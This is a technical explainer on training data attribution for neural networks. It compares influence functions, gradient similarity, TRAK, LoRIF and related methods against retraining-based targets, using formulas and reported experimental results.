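Retraining tests on random subsets remove much of the training data at once. Influence functions consider a smaller change, setting one example's weight to zero. For logistic regression, they predict the effect of retraining without that example (the leave-one-out effect) well. For neural networks, their predictions are often nearly unrelated to it, which is why earlier researchers called them "fragile". In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argued that the predictions are mostly accurate, but for a different quantity from the leave-one-out effect.

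### Five differences between influence functions and retraining

Bae and colleagues start from leave-one-out retraining and change one thing at a time until they arrive at the influence estimate:

| Change | Name of the difference it makes |
|---|---|
| Start from the finished model instead of from scratch | Warm-start gap |
| Penalise the parameters for moving away from the finished model | Proximity gap |
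| Penalise changes in the predictions instead of minimising the training loss | Non-convergence gap |
| Replace the network with a linear approximation | Linearisation error |
| Compute the inverse Hessian only approximately | Solver error |

They use "gap" for a difference between the exact answers to two questions, and "error" for a failure to compute an answer accurately.

The warm-start gap exists because many settings of a large network's parameters fit the training data about equally well. Training from scratch can therefore end at a very different setting from continuing to train the finished model, while influence functions describe only models close to the finished one. The proximity gap comes from $\lambda$, the small constant added to keep the matrix invertible. This penalises the squared distance from the finished parameters, which is roughly like limiting the number of training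 steps.

The non-convergence gap arises because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. If someone then removes an example and trains further, much of the change in the model may come from the extra training. Bae and colleagues therefore replace the training loss with one that the finished parameters $\theta^s$ already minimise. They call the result the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF:

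$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}}(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(y_i(\theta),\,y_i(\theta^s)\big)-\varepsilon L(z;\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the weight taken away from example $z$, so $\varepsilon=1/n$ stands for removal, and $y_i(\theta)$ is the model's output on training example $i$. $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far a new output $y$ is from the old output $y^s$. If $\ell_i(y)$ is the loss on example $i$ as a function of the output,

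$$D_i(y,y^s)=\ell_i(y)-\ell_i(y^s)-\nabla\ell_i(y^s)^\top(y-y^s)$$

For a squared-error loss, this is the squared distance between the two outputs, up to a constant factor. For the usual classification loss, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The labels cancel out in both cases. The PBRF thus describes a model that gets worse at $z$ while its parameters and its predictions on the training data stay close to what they were.

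The formula for influence functions follows directly. At $\theta^s$, the divergence and its slope are both zero, so its matrix of second derivatives is the Gauss–Newton matrix $G=\frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top H_iJ_i$. $J_i$ contains the derivatives of output $i$ with respect to the parameters, and $H_i$ the second derivatives of the loss with respect to that output. Setting the gradient of the whole objective to zero and differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ gives

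$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0}=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta^s)$$

This is the version of influence functions that people use for neural networks. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes it as the exact influence on a different object, but it is exact only for an infinitesimal change, and removing an example is a finite change.

### A model that stopped early

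An invented model with one parameter shows how much the choice of target matters. The model predicts the same number $\theta$ for everything, and its loss is half the squared error. The ten training examples have an average target value of 5, but training stopped when $\theta$ was 3. The table shows how removing an example with a target value of 8, or one with a target value of 4, changes $\theta$ when $\lambda=0$.

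| Measure | Target 8 removed | Target 4 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Train to the end on the other nine, compared with the stopped model | +1.67 | +2.11 |
| Train to the end on the other nine, compared with training to the end on all ten | −0.33 | +0.11 |
| PBRF | −0.56 | −0.11 |
| Influence estimate | −0.50 | −0.10 |

The numbers in the top row mostly reflect the extra training, which would have raised $\theta$ by 2 without any removal. The influence estimate is within 10% of the PBRF for both examples. But for the example with a target of 4, the PBRF and the comparison with all ten examples have opposite signs, even though both are computed exactly. The signs differ because the stopped model is below 4, so the example pulls it up, while the fully trained model is above 4, so the example pulls it down.

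### How closely influence functions follow each target

Bae and colleagues trained five networks on a tenth of the MNIST digits and removed 20 random examples, one at a time. They measured the change in test loss under three targets and compared it with the change that influence functions predicted. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation, then Spearman's rank correlation.

| Network | PBRF | Further training without the example | Retraining from scratch |
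|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.22, 0.35 | −0.55, 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93, 0.52 | 0.32, 0.25 | −0.19, 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.58 | −0.16, −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98, 0.77 | −0.28, −0.51 | 0.45, −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81, 0.76 | 0.02, 0.09 | 0.09, −0.06 |

With only 20 removals, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3, so influence functions may have had no relation to retraining from scratch. Their agreement with the PBRF is much too strong to be due to chance. But this agreement is weaker for the order of the examples, which matters most for attribution, than for the size of the effects. For LeNet, the rank correlation is only 0.52.

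They also measured each of the five differences as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data:

| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two hidden layers, Fashion-MNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
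| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The gaps are much larger than the errors for all three neural networks. The tiny linearisation errors are weaker evidence than they look, because removing one example should barely change the PBRF's solution, so even a linear approximation that predicted no change would come close. The correlations are better evidence that influence functions follow the PBRF.

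The sizes of these errors also depend on how the researchers train the model and compute the estimate. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and wider networks had less linearisation error. A larger $\lambda$ reduced both but widened the proximity gap, so influence functions more accurately estimated a quantity that was further from the effect of retraining.

The PBRF has had a lasting effect on how researchers justify influence functions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted it for language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls it a classical approach. But *Under the Influence* still gives the leave-one-out effect as the target of influence functions, so researchers haven't settled on a single target.

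### Further training from the finished model

One objection to the PBRF is that nobody trains models with its objective. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) point out that this objective is tailored to influence functions, and they propose a target that uses ordinary training.

They have in mind someone who has a finished model and its training data but can't repeat the original training, as often happens with models downloaded from Hugging Face. That person can't go back and find out how much an example contributed. They can, however, measure how sensitive the model is to the example now, by training it further with and without the example:

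$$a_i=\mathbb E_\xi\Big[g\big(q;\theta^s+\Delta\theta(D\setminus\{z_i\},\xi)\big)-g\big(q;\theta^s+\Delta\theta(D,\xi)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the parameters from further training, $g$ is the query's loss or another output, and $\xi$ is the random order of the data. Subtracting the result for the full dataset removes the effect of the extra training, as in the second row of the table for the one-parameter model.

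Wei and colleagues then show that gradient similarity and influence functions both approximate this quantity when further training is short. If the total training loss $R$ is nearly a straight line near $\theta^s$, and a penalty $\frac\lambda2\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2$ keeps the change small, then

$$\Delta\theta(D)=-\frac1\lambda\nabla R,\qquad \Delta\theta(D\setminus\{z_i\})=-\frac1\lambda\big(\nabla R-\nabla L(z_i)\big)$$

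The difference between them is $\nabla L(z_i)/\lambda$, so the effect on the query is $\nabla g(q)^\top\nabla L(z_i)/\lambda$, which is gradient similarity. Including the curvature of $R$ gives influence functions instead. If the finished model hasn't converged, including the curvature also adds a term that existing methods ignore.

Wei and colleagues tested the approximations with small networks on four tabular datasets, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and BERT on SST-2, a sentiment classification task. They left out each of 50 or 100 training examples in turn, averaged each effect over 100 runs of further training, and measured the cosine similarity between these effects and each method's scores.

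The gradient dot product was among the closest methods at the start, but its similarity fell as further training continued. LiSSA influence functions were steadier and sometimes improved, but never came as close as the dot product at its best. Using curvature seems to help over longer training, but it doesn't make the estimate especially good at any point. All the similarities were much lower on CIFAR-10 and SST-2, and Wei and colleagues question whether any of the methods approximates further training on these datasets.

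Although DataInf and TRAK are among the newer second-order methods, DataInf's scores were almost the same as the dot product's, with a typical cosine similarity above 0.95, and TRAK gave poor approximations with a single model. TRAK's good results on retraining tests came from averaging over many models, which isn't possible with only the finished model.

The dot product was generally better than the gradient cosine, as expected from the derivation, which doesn't scale the gradients to length one. But this scaling helped a great deal on C4 and in DATE-LM's search for unsafe conversations, probably because it limits the effect of very large gradients.

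### Averages and distributions over training runs

Retraining from scratch has a further problem as a target, because it varies between runs. K and Søgaard's leave-one-out effects for one random initialisation were almost uncorrelated with those for another, so no fixed set of scores could predict both. One solution is to average over the randomness $\xi$ in training, which gives the expected leave-one-out effect:

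$$\bar\Delta_i=\mathbb E_\xi\big[f(q;\theta(D,\xi))\big]-\mathbb E_\xi\big[f(q;\theta(D\setminus\{z_i\},\xi))\big]$$

In their 2024 paper on SOURCE, Bae and colleagues likewise define an attribution score as an example's importance for the expected output.

Removing an example can change the result of every training run without changing the average over runs. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 in every run, but without a certain example the probability is 0.1 in half the runs and 0.9 in the other half. The expected leave-one-out effect is zero, even though the probability changes by 0.4 in every run. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes predicting how the whole distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the dataset. This approach can identify examples that change the distribution drastically,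 even if they don't change its mean.

They also connect influence functions to unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example through the training run. Give $z$ the weight $1+\varepsilon$ whenever it occurs, so that a step on a batch of $B$ examples becomes

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\frac{\eta_k}{B}\sum_{i=1}^B(1+\delta_{ki}\varepsilon)\nabla_\theta L(z_{ki};\theta_k)$$

where $\delta_{ki}$ is 1 if the $i$th example in the batch is $z$ and 0 otherwise. Differentiating the final parameters with respect to $\varepsilon$ gives the effect of reweighting $z$ in this run. The result depends on when the model trained on $z$. If an example comes from an early stage of training and the model later forgets it, unrolling can take this into account. Influence functions can't, because they assume that the final parameters are optimal for the data from both stages.

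Without assuming that the loss has a single minimum, Mlodozeniec and colleagues nevertheless find that influence functions are a limit of unrolled differentiation. This justifies influence functions without relying on the PBRF's unusual objective.

### Exact influence values for a simple classifier

All these comparisons mix differences between questions with errors in the estimates. Li and colleagues, who introduced the counterfactual specification, separated the two by using a model simple enough that they could compute the effects accurately. They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 Fashion-MNIST images, with a penalty that gives the loss a single minimum. For each of 1,000 queries, they ranked 1,000 training images under different specifications, and repeated this with three random samples. They also ran a smaller check with a convolutional network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

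The table gives Kendall's correlation between the rankings. A value of 0.408 means that about 70% of pairs are in the same order, and a value of 0.043 means about 52%. A dash marks a comparison without a reported value.

| Part changed | Rankings compared | Logistic regression | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
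| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Change to the data | Removal and upweighting by 0.00001 | 0.980 | – |
| Change to the data | Removal and upweighting by 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Change to the data | Removal and upweighting by 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| Training process | One step and inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 | 0.058 |

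The soft margin is the log-odds of the right answer, which always rises when the loss falls. The two measures therefore rank training examples identically when there is a single query and a single outcome per example, but their averages can rank examples differently. Suppose that removing one example leaves the right answer with a probability of 0.5 in two training runs, while removing another leaves it with 0.2 in one run and 0.85 in the other. The second removal has a higher average loss (0.89 against 0.69) but also a higher average log-odds (0.17 against 0), so it looks more harmful when measured by loss and less harmful when measured by log-odds.

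If a training step raises the logit of the right class by 0.1 and that of the highest-scoring wrong class by 0.3, it counts as helpful under the logit, which ignores the other classes, but harmful under the hard margin, which compares those two logits. The hard margin ignores the remaining classes, but this makes little difference when they have almost no probability, which may be why it agrees so well with the loss on the convolutional network.

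In logistic regression, the results for removal and upweighting depend more on the size of the change than on its direction. If the training loss is an average over the 20,000 images, removing an image takes away a weight of 0.00005, while upweighting it by 0.1 is like adding 2,000 copies. For changes closer in size to removal, the correlation is at least 0.96, so removing and upweighting an example are nearly equivalent tests here.

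On the convolutional network, removal and upweighting gave unrelated rankings, although Li and colleagues describe the pattern as qualitatively the same. They also found that the two effects had the same sign for only 5% to 11% of the training images, far below the 50% expected by chance, which suggests a different cause. The network had probably not converged, so further optimisation would shift its output in the same direction whichever image changed. Li and colleagues reverse the sign of removal effects to make them comparable with upweighting, which would turn that shared shift into almost complete disagreement about signs. An identical shift for every image would leave the ranking unchanged, but small differences in where each optimisation stopped could alter it. Subtracting the effect of further training on the full data, as Wei and colleagues do, would help test this explanation.

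The near-zero correlation between one training step and the inverse-Hessian response is the most striking result, because it shows that gradient similarity and influence functions measure different things. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found that the two methods rank texts much alike, but they used a crude approximation to the inverse Hessian. The one-step and inverse-Hessian rankings still overlap more at the top than their correlation suggests. Their top 5% share 38% of the images for logistic regression and 28% for the convolutional network, compared with 5% for random rankings.

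### The common form of the scores

Li and colleagues also show that most model-based scores have the same local structure. By the chain rule, each gradient splits into a part that concerns the model's output and a part that connects the output to the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta B(q)=J_q^\top s_B(q),\qquad \nabla_\theta L(z)=J_z^\top s_L(z)$$

The behaviour signal $s_B(q)$ describes how the measured behaviour depends on the model's output for the query. The training signal $s_L(z)$ describes how the loss depends on the output for the training example, so it reflects the model's error on that example. $J_q$ and $J_z$ are the derivatives of the two outputs with respect to the parameters.

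Suppose that giving $z$ a little more weight $\alpha$ changes the parameters at the rate $d\theta/d\alpha=-R_T\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$. The matrix $R_T$ depends on the training process. For a single step, it is the step size times the identity matrix, and for re-optimisation, it is the inverse Hessian. The behaviour then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dB}{d\alpha}=-\,s_B(q)^\top\,\underbrace{J_qR_TJ_z^\top}_{K_T(q,z)}\,s_L(z)$$

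The interaction kernel $K_T$ describes how strongly a change in the output on $z$ carries over to the query under that training process. The earlier formula for the mislabelled cat is a special case with one training step in the last layer, where the kernel is proportional to the dot product of the two internal vectors and both signals are error vectors.

| Method | Behaviour signal | Interaction kernel | Training signal |
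|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | None | Similarity of internal vectors | None |
| Gradient dot product | Full | One training step | Full |
| Gradient cosine | Scaled by gradient length | One training step | Scaled by gradient length |
| TracIn | Full, at each checkpoint | One step at each checkpoint | Full, at each checkpoint |
| Influence functions | Full | Inverse Hessian | Full |
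| TRAK as published | Log-odds | Inverse curvature of compressed gradients | Factor close to $1-p$ |
| TRAK, log-odds only | Log-odds | Inverse curvature of compressed gradients | The same for every example |

This helps explain several of the earlier reversals. For a model with a single output, $s_L(z)$ is a number, and dividing the gradient by its length removes everything about $s_L(z)$ except its sign. The cosine therefore ignores how wrong the model is about a training example. This is useful when the model has memorised the example it learned a fact from, but the effect of a training step depends on the size of that error. Dropping the training signal from TRAK had a similar advantage on FTRACE. Representation similarity drops both signals, and restoring them made it so good at finding wrong answers to the science questions.

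BM25 doesn't have this structure because it uses no gradients. Datamodels don't either, since they estimate effects directly from retrained models.

### Difference of question or approximation error

Li and colleagues argue that differences in specification are a more fundamental source of disagreement than approximation error. In their logistic regression, such differences alone make two exact rankings almost unrelated. This result doesn't show how much of the disagreement on large models comes from these differences, because nobody has exact influence values for those models.

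Their results also show that approximation error grows with the size of the change. They raised the size of a single training step from 0.01 to 1 and compared its actual effect with the linear estimate. As the step grew, the actual and estimated rankings agreed less for the loss and the hard margin. Agreement did not fall for the logit, which is a linear function of the parameters in logistic regression. Inverse-Hessian scores also became less accurate as the upweighting increased.

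The linearisation error also rose sharply as Bae and colleagues removed more of the training data, from 10% to 90%. Their finding that errors are small compared with gaps therefore applies to removing one example, whereas an LDS evaluation often removes half the training set.

Solver error can also be larger than in their experiments, where they ran LiSSA for 5,000 or 10,000 steps on small networks. ASTRA improved LDS largely by computing the inverse more accurately, without changing how influence functions are defined.

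When two methods disagree, it isn't always clear whether they measure different things or approximate the same thing with error. Li and colleagues treat gradient similarity as measuring the effect of a single step and influence functions as measuring the effect of re-optimisation. Wei and colleagues use the same formulas but treat both methods as approximations to further training, so any disagreement between the two involves approximation error.

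A more serious objection is that almost any score is exact if we are free to invent the target. Li and colleagues constructed a training process that makes representation similarity exact. The same can be done for BM25, using a model that stores one number for each word and outputs the sum of the numbers for a query's words. Training on a text adds each word's BM25 weight in that text to the word's number, so the output rises by exactly the BM25 score. BM25 has no approximation error for this target, but it still provides no information about the language model.

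A target is informative only if someone can measure it without using the score, and so could find that the score is wrong. The PBRF meets this condition. Bae and colleagues trained the actual network on the PBRF's objective and found imperfect agreement with influence functions, especially for LeNet's ranking. The model invented for BM25 can't disagree with the score because its training rule is the score itself. Li and colleagues use the construction for representation similarity to show what the score leaves out. Their main comparisons involve losses, logits, removals and training steps that researchers already use.

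A measurable target can still be irrelevant. Someone who wants to know whether a model would still give an answer if its developer had never used a publisher's books has already specified both the change to the data and the training process. More computation can reduce the approximation error in a PBRF estimate, but even the exact PBRF can have the wrong sign for this purpose, as it did for the example with a target of 4.

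## Tests of whether metrics and methods agree

When specifications differ, even exact influence values can rank training examples in nearly unrelated orders. Different metrics can still favour the same methods, though. In *LoRIF*, Li and colleagues plotted the LDS of several methods on GPT2-small against their tail-patch scores. The points lie close to a straight line, with representation similarity the furthest from it.

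### LDS against the tail-patch score

Li and colleagues used 232,585 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the training set and 487 other passages as queries. For the LDS, they drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained five models on each. In their tail-patch test, the model takes its extra training step on all of a query's highest-scored passages together.

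Each point in the plot is one method at one setting, and every method except representation similarity uses gradients. One of them, LoGRA, compresses each layer's gradient matrix with random matrices on both sides, as TrackStar does, and stores the result. LoRIF goes a step further and stores the compressed matrix $\tilde G$ as a product of two thin ones:

$$\tilde G\approx uv^\top,\qquad u\in\mathbb R^{d_2\times c},\quad v\in\mathbb R^{d_1\times c}$$

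With $c=1$, a 100 by 100 matrix shrinks from 10,000 numbers to 200, so LoRIF can start from larger matrices and still take up less space.

The table gives LDS scores on GPT2-small and, from a separate experiment, tail-patch scores on OLMo-3-7B. Ranges cover scores at different amounts of compression.

| Method | LDS, GPT2-small | Tail-patch score, OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.010 | +0.144% |
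| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | +0.411% |
| LoGRA | 0.137 to 0.312 | +0.546% |
| LoRIF | 0.139 to 0.343 | +0.495% to +0.986% |
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | – |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns when each uses its best setting. LoRIF also beats LoGRA on Apertus-70B, with tail-patch scores of 0.262% and 0.391% against LoGRA's 0.177%. Li and colleagues conclude that the tail-patch score can stand in for the LDS on models of this size.

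The gaps between methods are less consistent than their order. On GPT2-small, the gradient dot product scores less than a fifth of LoGRA's best LDS, but on OLMo-3-7B it scores three quarters of LoGRA's tail-patch score. The two comparisons use different models and amounts of compression, so the metric may not be the cause. A smaller gap would still be expected on a tail-patch test, because the dot product is already close to what that test measures.

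Li and colleagues suspect that representation similarity is the exception because it uses no gradients, and so doesn't find the examples that would change the parameters most in the extra training step. This can only be part of the reason, since a large parameter change raises the score only if it also helps with the query. Their explanation supports the earlier objection that the tail-patch score favours gradient methods by construction.

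### Methods that share a formula

EK-FAC, LoGRA and LoRIF all estimate the same quantity, the product of two gradients with an inverse curvature matrix between them, and differ mainly in how much information they lose. LoGRA's LDS rises from 0.137 to 0.312 as it keeps more of each gradient. When Li and colleagues stored LoRIF's larger matrices in full instead of as thin factors, its LDS rose from 0.343 to 0.388, close to EK-FAC's 0.394.

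Much of the comparison therefore varies the approximation error while keeping the specification fixed. A noisier estimate of the same quantity should do worse on any metric that the quantity helps to predict, so it is unsurprising that the LDS and the tail-patch score fall together. The straight-line relationship between the two scores provides little evidence about the reversals on FTRACE and C4, which were between methods that use different information, such as BM25 and TRAK.

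Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether the agreement extends to lexical methods. In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) trained a 50-million-parameter model on web text and measured the LDS on five sets of questions. The average LDS was 0.051 for BM25, 0.118 for TRAK and 0.174 for a version of TracIn that scales gradients to unit length. On C4, the gradient cosine also had a higher tail-patch score than BM25. But TRAK's tail-patch score on the Wikipedia sentences was about zero, well below BM25's. The models and data differ, so a direct test would need to use both metrics on one model, with BM25 among the methods.

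Even under the LDS alone, the ranking of methods can change with the size of the subsets. On one of their question sets, Min and colleagues compared BM25 with the sum of their own method's scores for individual examples. BM25 had the higher correlation when the subsets kept 20%, 50% or 80% of the data, but the lower one when they kept 90%, 95% or 99%. Its correlation was 0.297 at 50% and −0.688 at 95%. Models trained on 95% of the data differ little from one another, so noise may explain much of that drop.

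### Removing single passages and groups

Li and colleagues checked LoRIF against LoGRA in two more experiments, using the settings with which they reached an LDS of 0.343 and 0.312.

Li and colleagues ran the leave-one-out check on 1,024 training passages. Before computing any scores, they randomly picked 50 passages to remove, one at a time. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and one model without each of the 50, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Runs with the same seed had the same starting weights and went through the data in the same order. Removing a passage left its batch one example short and did not change later batches. LoRIF's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.397 with the measured effects, and LoGRA's had 0.365.

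These correlations are higher than those Bae and colleagues found between influence functions and retraining from scratch. Matching the runs and averaging over 50 seeds removes much of the noise that K and Søgaard found, so some of the earlier failures may have come from the measurements rather than the methods.

LoRIF's lead is less certain. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (0.385 to 0.408 for LoRIF and 0.353 to 0.377 for LoGRA), but they account only for variation in the choice of queries. All 487 queries share the same 50 removed passages, and removing a different 50 could give a different gap. The two methods also set the regularisation constant $\lambda$ by different rules. With so few training passages, LoRIF's rule makes $\lambda$ dozens of times larger relative to the gradients than LoGRA's does in the biggest layers, and other experiments have shown that $\lambda$ alone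 can change a method's results a lot.

For the group-removal test, Li and colleagues went back to the full training set. For each of 10 queries, they removed either the highest-scored or the lowest-scored passages and retrained with three seeds. The table shows the average change in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

| Passages removed | Highest-scored, LoRIF | Highest-scored, LoGRA | Lowest-scored, LoRIF | Lowest-scored, LoGRA |
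|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| 1% | +2.87 | +2.77 | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| 10% | +7.87 | +7.63 | −2.65 | −2.50 |
| 25% | +13.11 | +12.71 | −4.25 | −4.14 |

Both methods clearly find passages that matter to the query. Removing the lowest-scored quarter improves the predictions, even though the model then trains on less data for fewer steps. The differences between the methods are much smaller. LoRIF does slightly better in every row except the one for removing only the top 128 passages, where the confidence interval includes zero. When the highest-scored passages are removed, the interval for the difference between the methods excludes zero only at 25%.

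LoRIF beats LoGRA on the LDS, the tail-patch score, the leave-one-out check and most of the group removals. The two are effectively tied when the top 128 passages are removed, which is the group removal closest to what the tail-patch test uses. Li and colleagues didn't run the leave-one-out or group-removal tests on representation similarity, the gradient dot product or EK-FAC, so the agreement across all four metrics covers only two closely related methods.

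None of the four metrics requires factual support. The closest check to one that does is Li and colleagues' test, in which the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each method's top training example was to the query. LoRIF averaged 3.04 and LoGRA 2.49 on OLMo-3-7B, and 2.91 and 2.24 on Apertus-70B. LoRIF, the better approximation, therefore also scored higher on a measure that involves no change to the training. But a relevant example need not state a fact, and the check included neither BM25 nor an embedding model, the methods most likely to do well on it.

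### Comparing the methods with each other

Researchers can also compare methods by how similar their scores are, instead of testing them against labels or retrained models. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) did this for 12 methods in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets, producing 35 models. The datasets cover general instructions, mathematics, programming, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each model, they compared the methods on 1,000 randomly chosen training documents.

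Four of the methods use gradients: the dot product, the cosine, a version corrected for the optimiser and a second-order method. Three use the model's internal states, two use separate embedding models and three are lexical. Unlike ordinary BM25, the lexical methods give each document a vector of its BM25 scores against all the training documents, then measure how similar two documents' vectors are. Every method therefore compares vectors, which one of the three measures requires.

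That measure is representational alignment. Let the rows of $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the vectors that two methods assign to the same documents, after subtracting the averages. Then

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\lVert R_1^\top R_2\rVert_F^2}{\lVert R_1^\top R_1\rVert_F\,\lVert R_2^\top R_2\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. One can also calculate it by making a table of the similarity between every two documents under each method and taking the cosine of the two tables. It is 1 if both methods see the same documents as alike, even if their vectors have different lengths.

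Functional alignment compares the attribution scores themselves. For each query, Schoenegger and Roth rank all documents by each method and calculate the rank correlation between methods. They also use rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

For the third measure, cross-method predictability, they draw 2,000 random pairs of documents for each query and try to predict which document in a pair one method prefers from the difference $x$ between the other method's scores. The predictor is a logistic regression with a single weight $w$, fitted separately for each query on 80% of the pairs:

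$$P(\text{first document preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\tilde x}}$$

Here $\tilde x$ is $x$ rescaled to mean zero and variance one. The result is the accuracy on the remaining pairs, and guessing would give 0.5.

### How far the families agree

Methods from different families agree little on any of the three measures, with a few exceptions. The rank correlation between gradient methods and embedding models is negligible. Predictability is consistently above 0.75 only between methods of the same family, and the only cross-family pairs above 0.65 combine a lexical method with an embedding model. The methods group in much the same way across models and datasets, so the low agreement is not specific to one setting.

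Methods in the same family don't always agree. On the general instruction data, predictability between the optimiser-corrected gradients and the second-order method is only 0.56. Rank correlations show a clear family pattern only for the two embedding models.

Schoenegger and Roth also read the nearest neighbours of individual documents to see why the methods differ. BM25 often matched documents because they shared a prompt template, such as a description of the person asking the question. Gradients and internal states sometimes grouped documents that call for similar behaviour. For example, refusals of harmful requests appeared next to questions about the model's knowledge cutoff. In instruction data, shared words may therefore be boilerplate rather than the rare names that help BM25 in fact tracing.

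The oddest result is that the gradient methods and the second-order method predict each other's pairwise choices well, even though Schoenegger and Roth describe the rank correlation between them as negligible, if higher than between families. They conclude that the Hessian changes the scores but keeps the information about which of two documents is more relevant.

The definitions allow a simpler explanation. Two methods with a Kendall correlation of $\tau$, which Schoenegger and Roth also report, put a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs in the same order. A predictor with a single weight can do little more than copy the other method's choice if $w$ is positive or reverse it if $w$ is negative. Apart from small effects of the rescaling and of sampling, its accuracy for a query is therefore at most

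$$\frac{1+|\tau|}{2}$$

An accuracy of 0.75 requires a $\tau$ of about 0.5 or −0.5. If two methods have a correlation near zero on a query, one method's choices can't be used to predict the other's well on that query. But if $\tau$ is 0.6 for half the queries and −0.6 for the other half, the average correlation is 0 even though the accuracy is 0.8 for every query.

Something like this may have happened here, with the sign varying between queries, models or datasets. The near-zero average is surprising in any case, because Schoenegger and Roth approximate the inverse Hessian with DataInf's formula, and Wei and colleagues found that DataInf's scores were almost proportional to the dot product's. The signs of the fitted weights would show whether the sign varies. If many are negative, one method often ranks as most helpful the documents that the other ranks as least helpful, and nobody could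 substitute one for the other without knowing the sign for each query.

### Agreement at the top and agreement overall

Earlier studies found that methods from different families could do about equally well on practical tasks even though their rankings correlated only weakly. Schoenegger and Roth suggest this is because many tasks depend on the relative importance of some documents, not on the order of the whole training set. The clearest example is a task that uses only the top of the ranking.

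Suppose two methods rank 1,000 documents and put the same ten at the top in the same order, but their rankings of the other 990 are unrelated. Spearman's correlation between the full rankings is about 0.03. But a test that removes the top ten documents would give both methods the same result, because it removes the same documents in each case.

Two methods' rankings can also correlate strongly while their top tens have no document in common. If the second method moves the first method's top ten to the bottom and leaves the rest in order, the correlation is 0.94. Neither the correlation nor the top-ten overlap alone shows how the methods would compare on a removal test.

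Two methods can score equally well with different documents at the top. An FTRACE query has 83 supporting examples on average, so two methods could fill their top tens with entirely different correct examples and both have a perfect MRR.

Schoenegger and Roth call their explanation a hypothesis because they deliberately measured agreement between methods, not performance on tasks. To test it, they propose running tasks that depend to different degrees on the whole ranking and checking whether cross-method predictability forecasts how similarly two methods perform. Cross-method predictability may be a poor choice for tasks that use only the top of the ranking, since it is based on pairs drawn at random from all 1,000 documents. If the draws were uniform, fewer than one pair in 50 would include a top-ten document. Rank-biased overlap suits such tasks better, and it is high only between the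 embedding models.

Another limitation is that a random sample of 1,000 documents from a much larger training set may contain few or none of those that matter most for a query. The methods would then mostly be ranking documents that have hardly any effect, and disagreement over those is little evidence of whether the methods would find the same influential documents.

An experiment with image generators shows how far agreement at the top can go. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, trained an embedding model, TIDE, to reproduce the rankings of a second-order method called TID. For each pair of training images, TIDE learns which one TID ranks higher. If TID puts them at positions $r_1$ and $r_2$, the pair has the weight

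$$\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+r_1)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+r_2)}\right|$$

Getting positions 1 and 2 the right way round therefore counts about 40 times as much as positions 11 and 12.

To compare the methods, Liu and colleagues removed the top-ranked 2% of training images for each generated image, retrained the model and generated the images again from the same random noise. They then measured how well they could distinguish the changes from those caused by random removal, where 0.5 means no difference and 1 means perfect separation. The MUCS method makes the model forget a generated image, then checks which training images the model handles worse.

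| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 (paintings) | MS-COCO (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of CLIP vectors | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

TIDE computes no gradients when it scores images, yet it comes close to TID on all three datasets and slightly exceeds it on CIFAR-10. An embedding trained to match a gradient method can thus replace it on a test of the top 2%. CLIP, which was not trained to match TID, does much worse. The removal test does not measure how closely TIDE follows TID further down the ranking.

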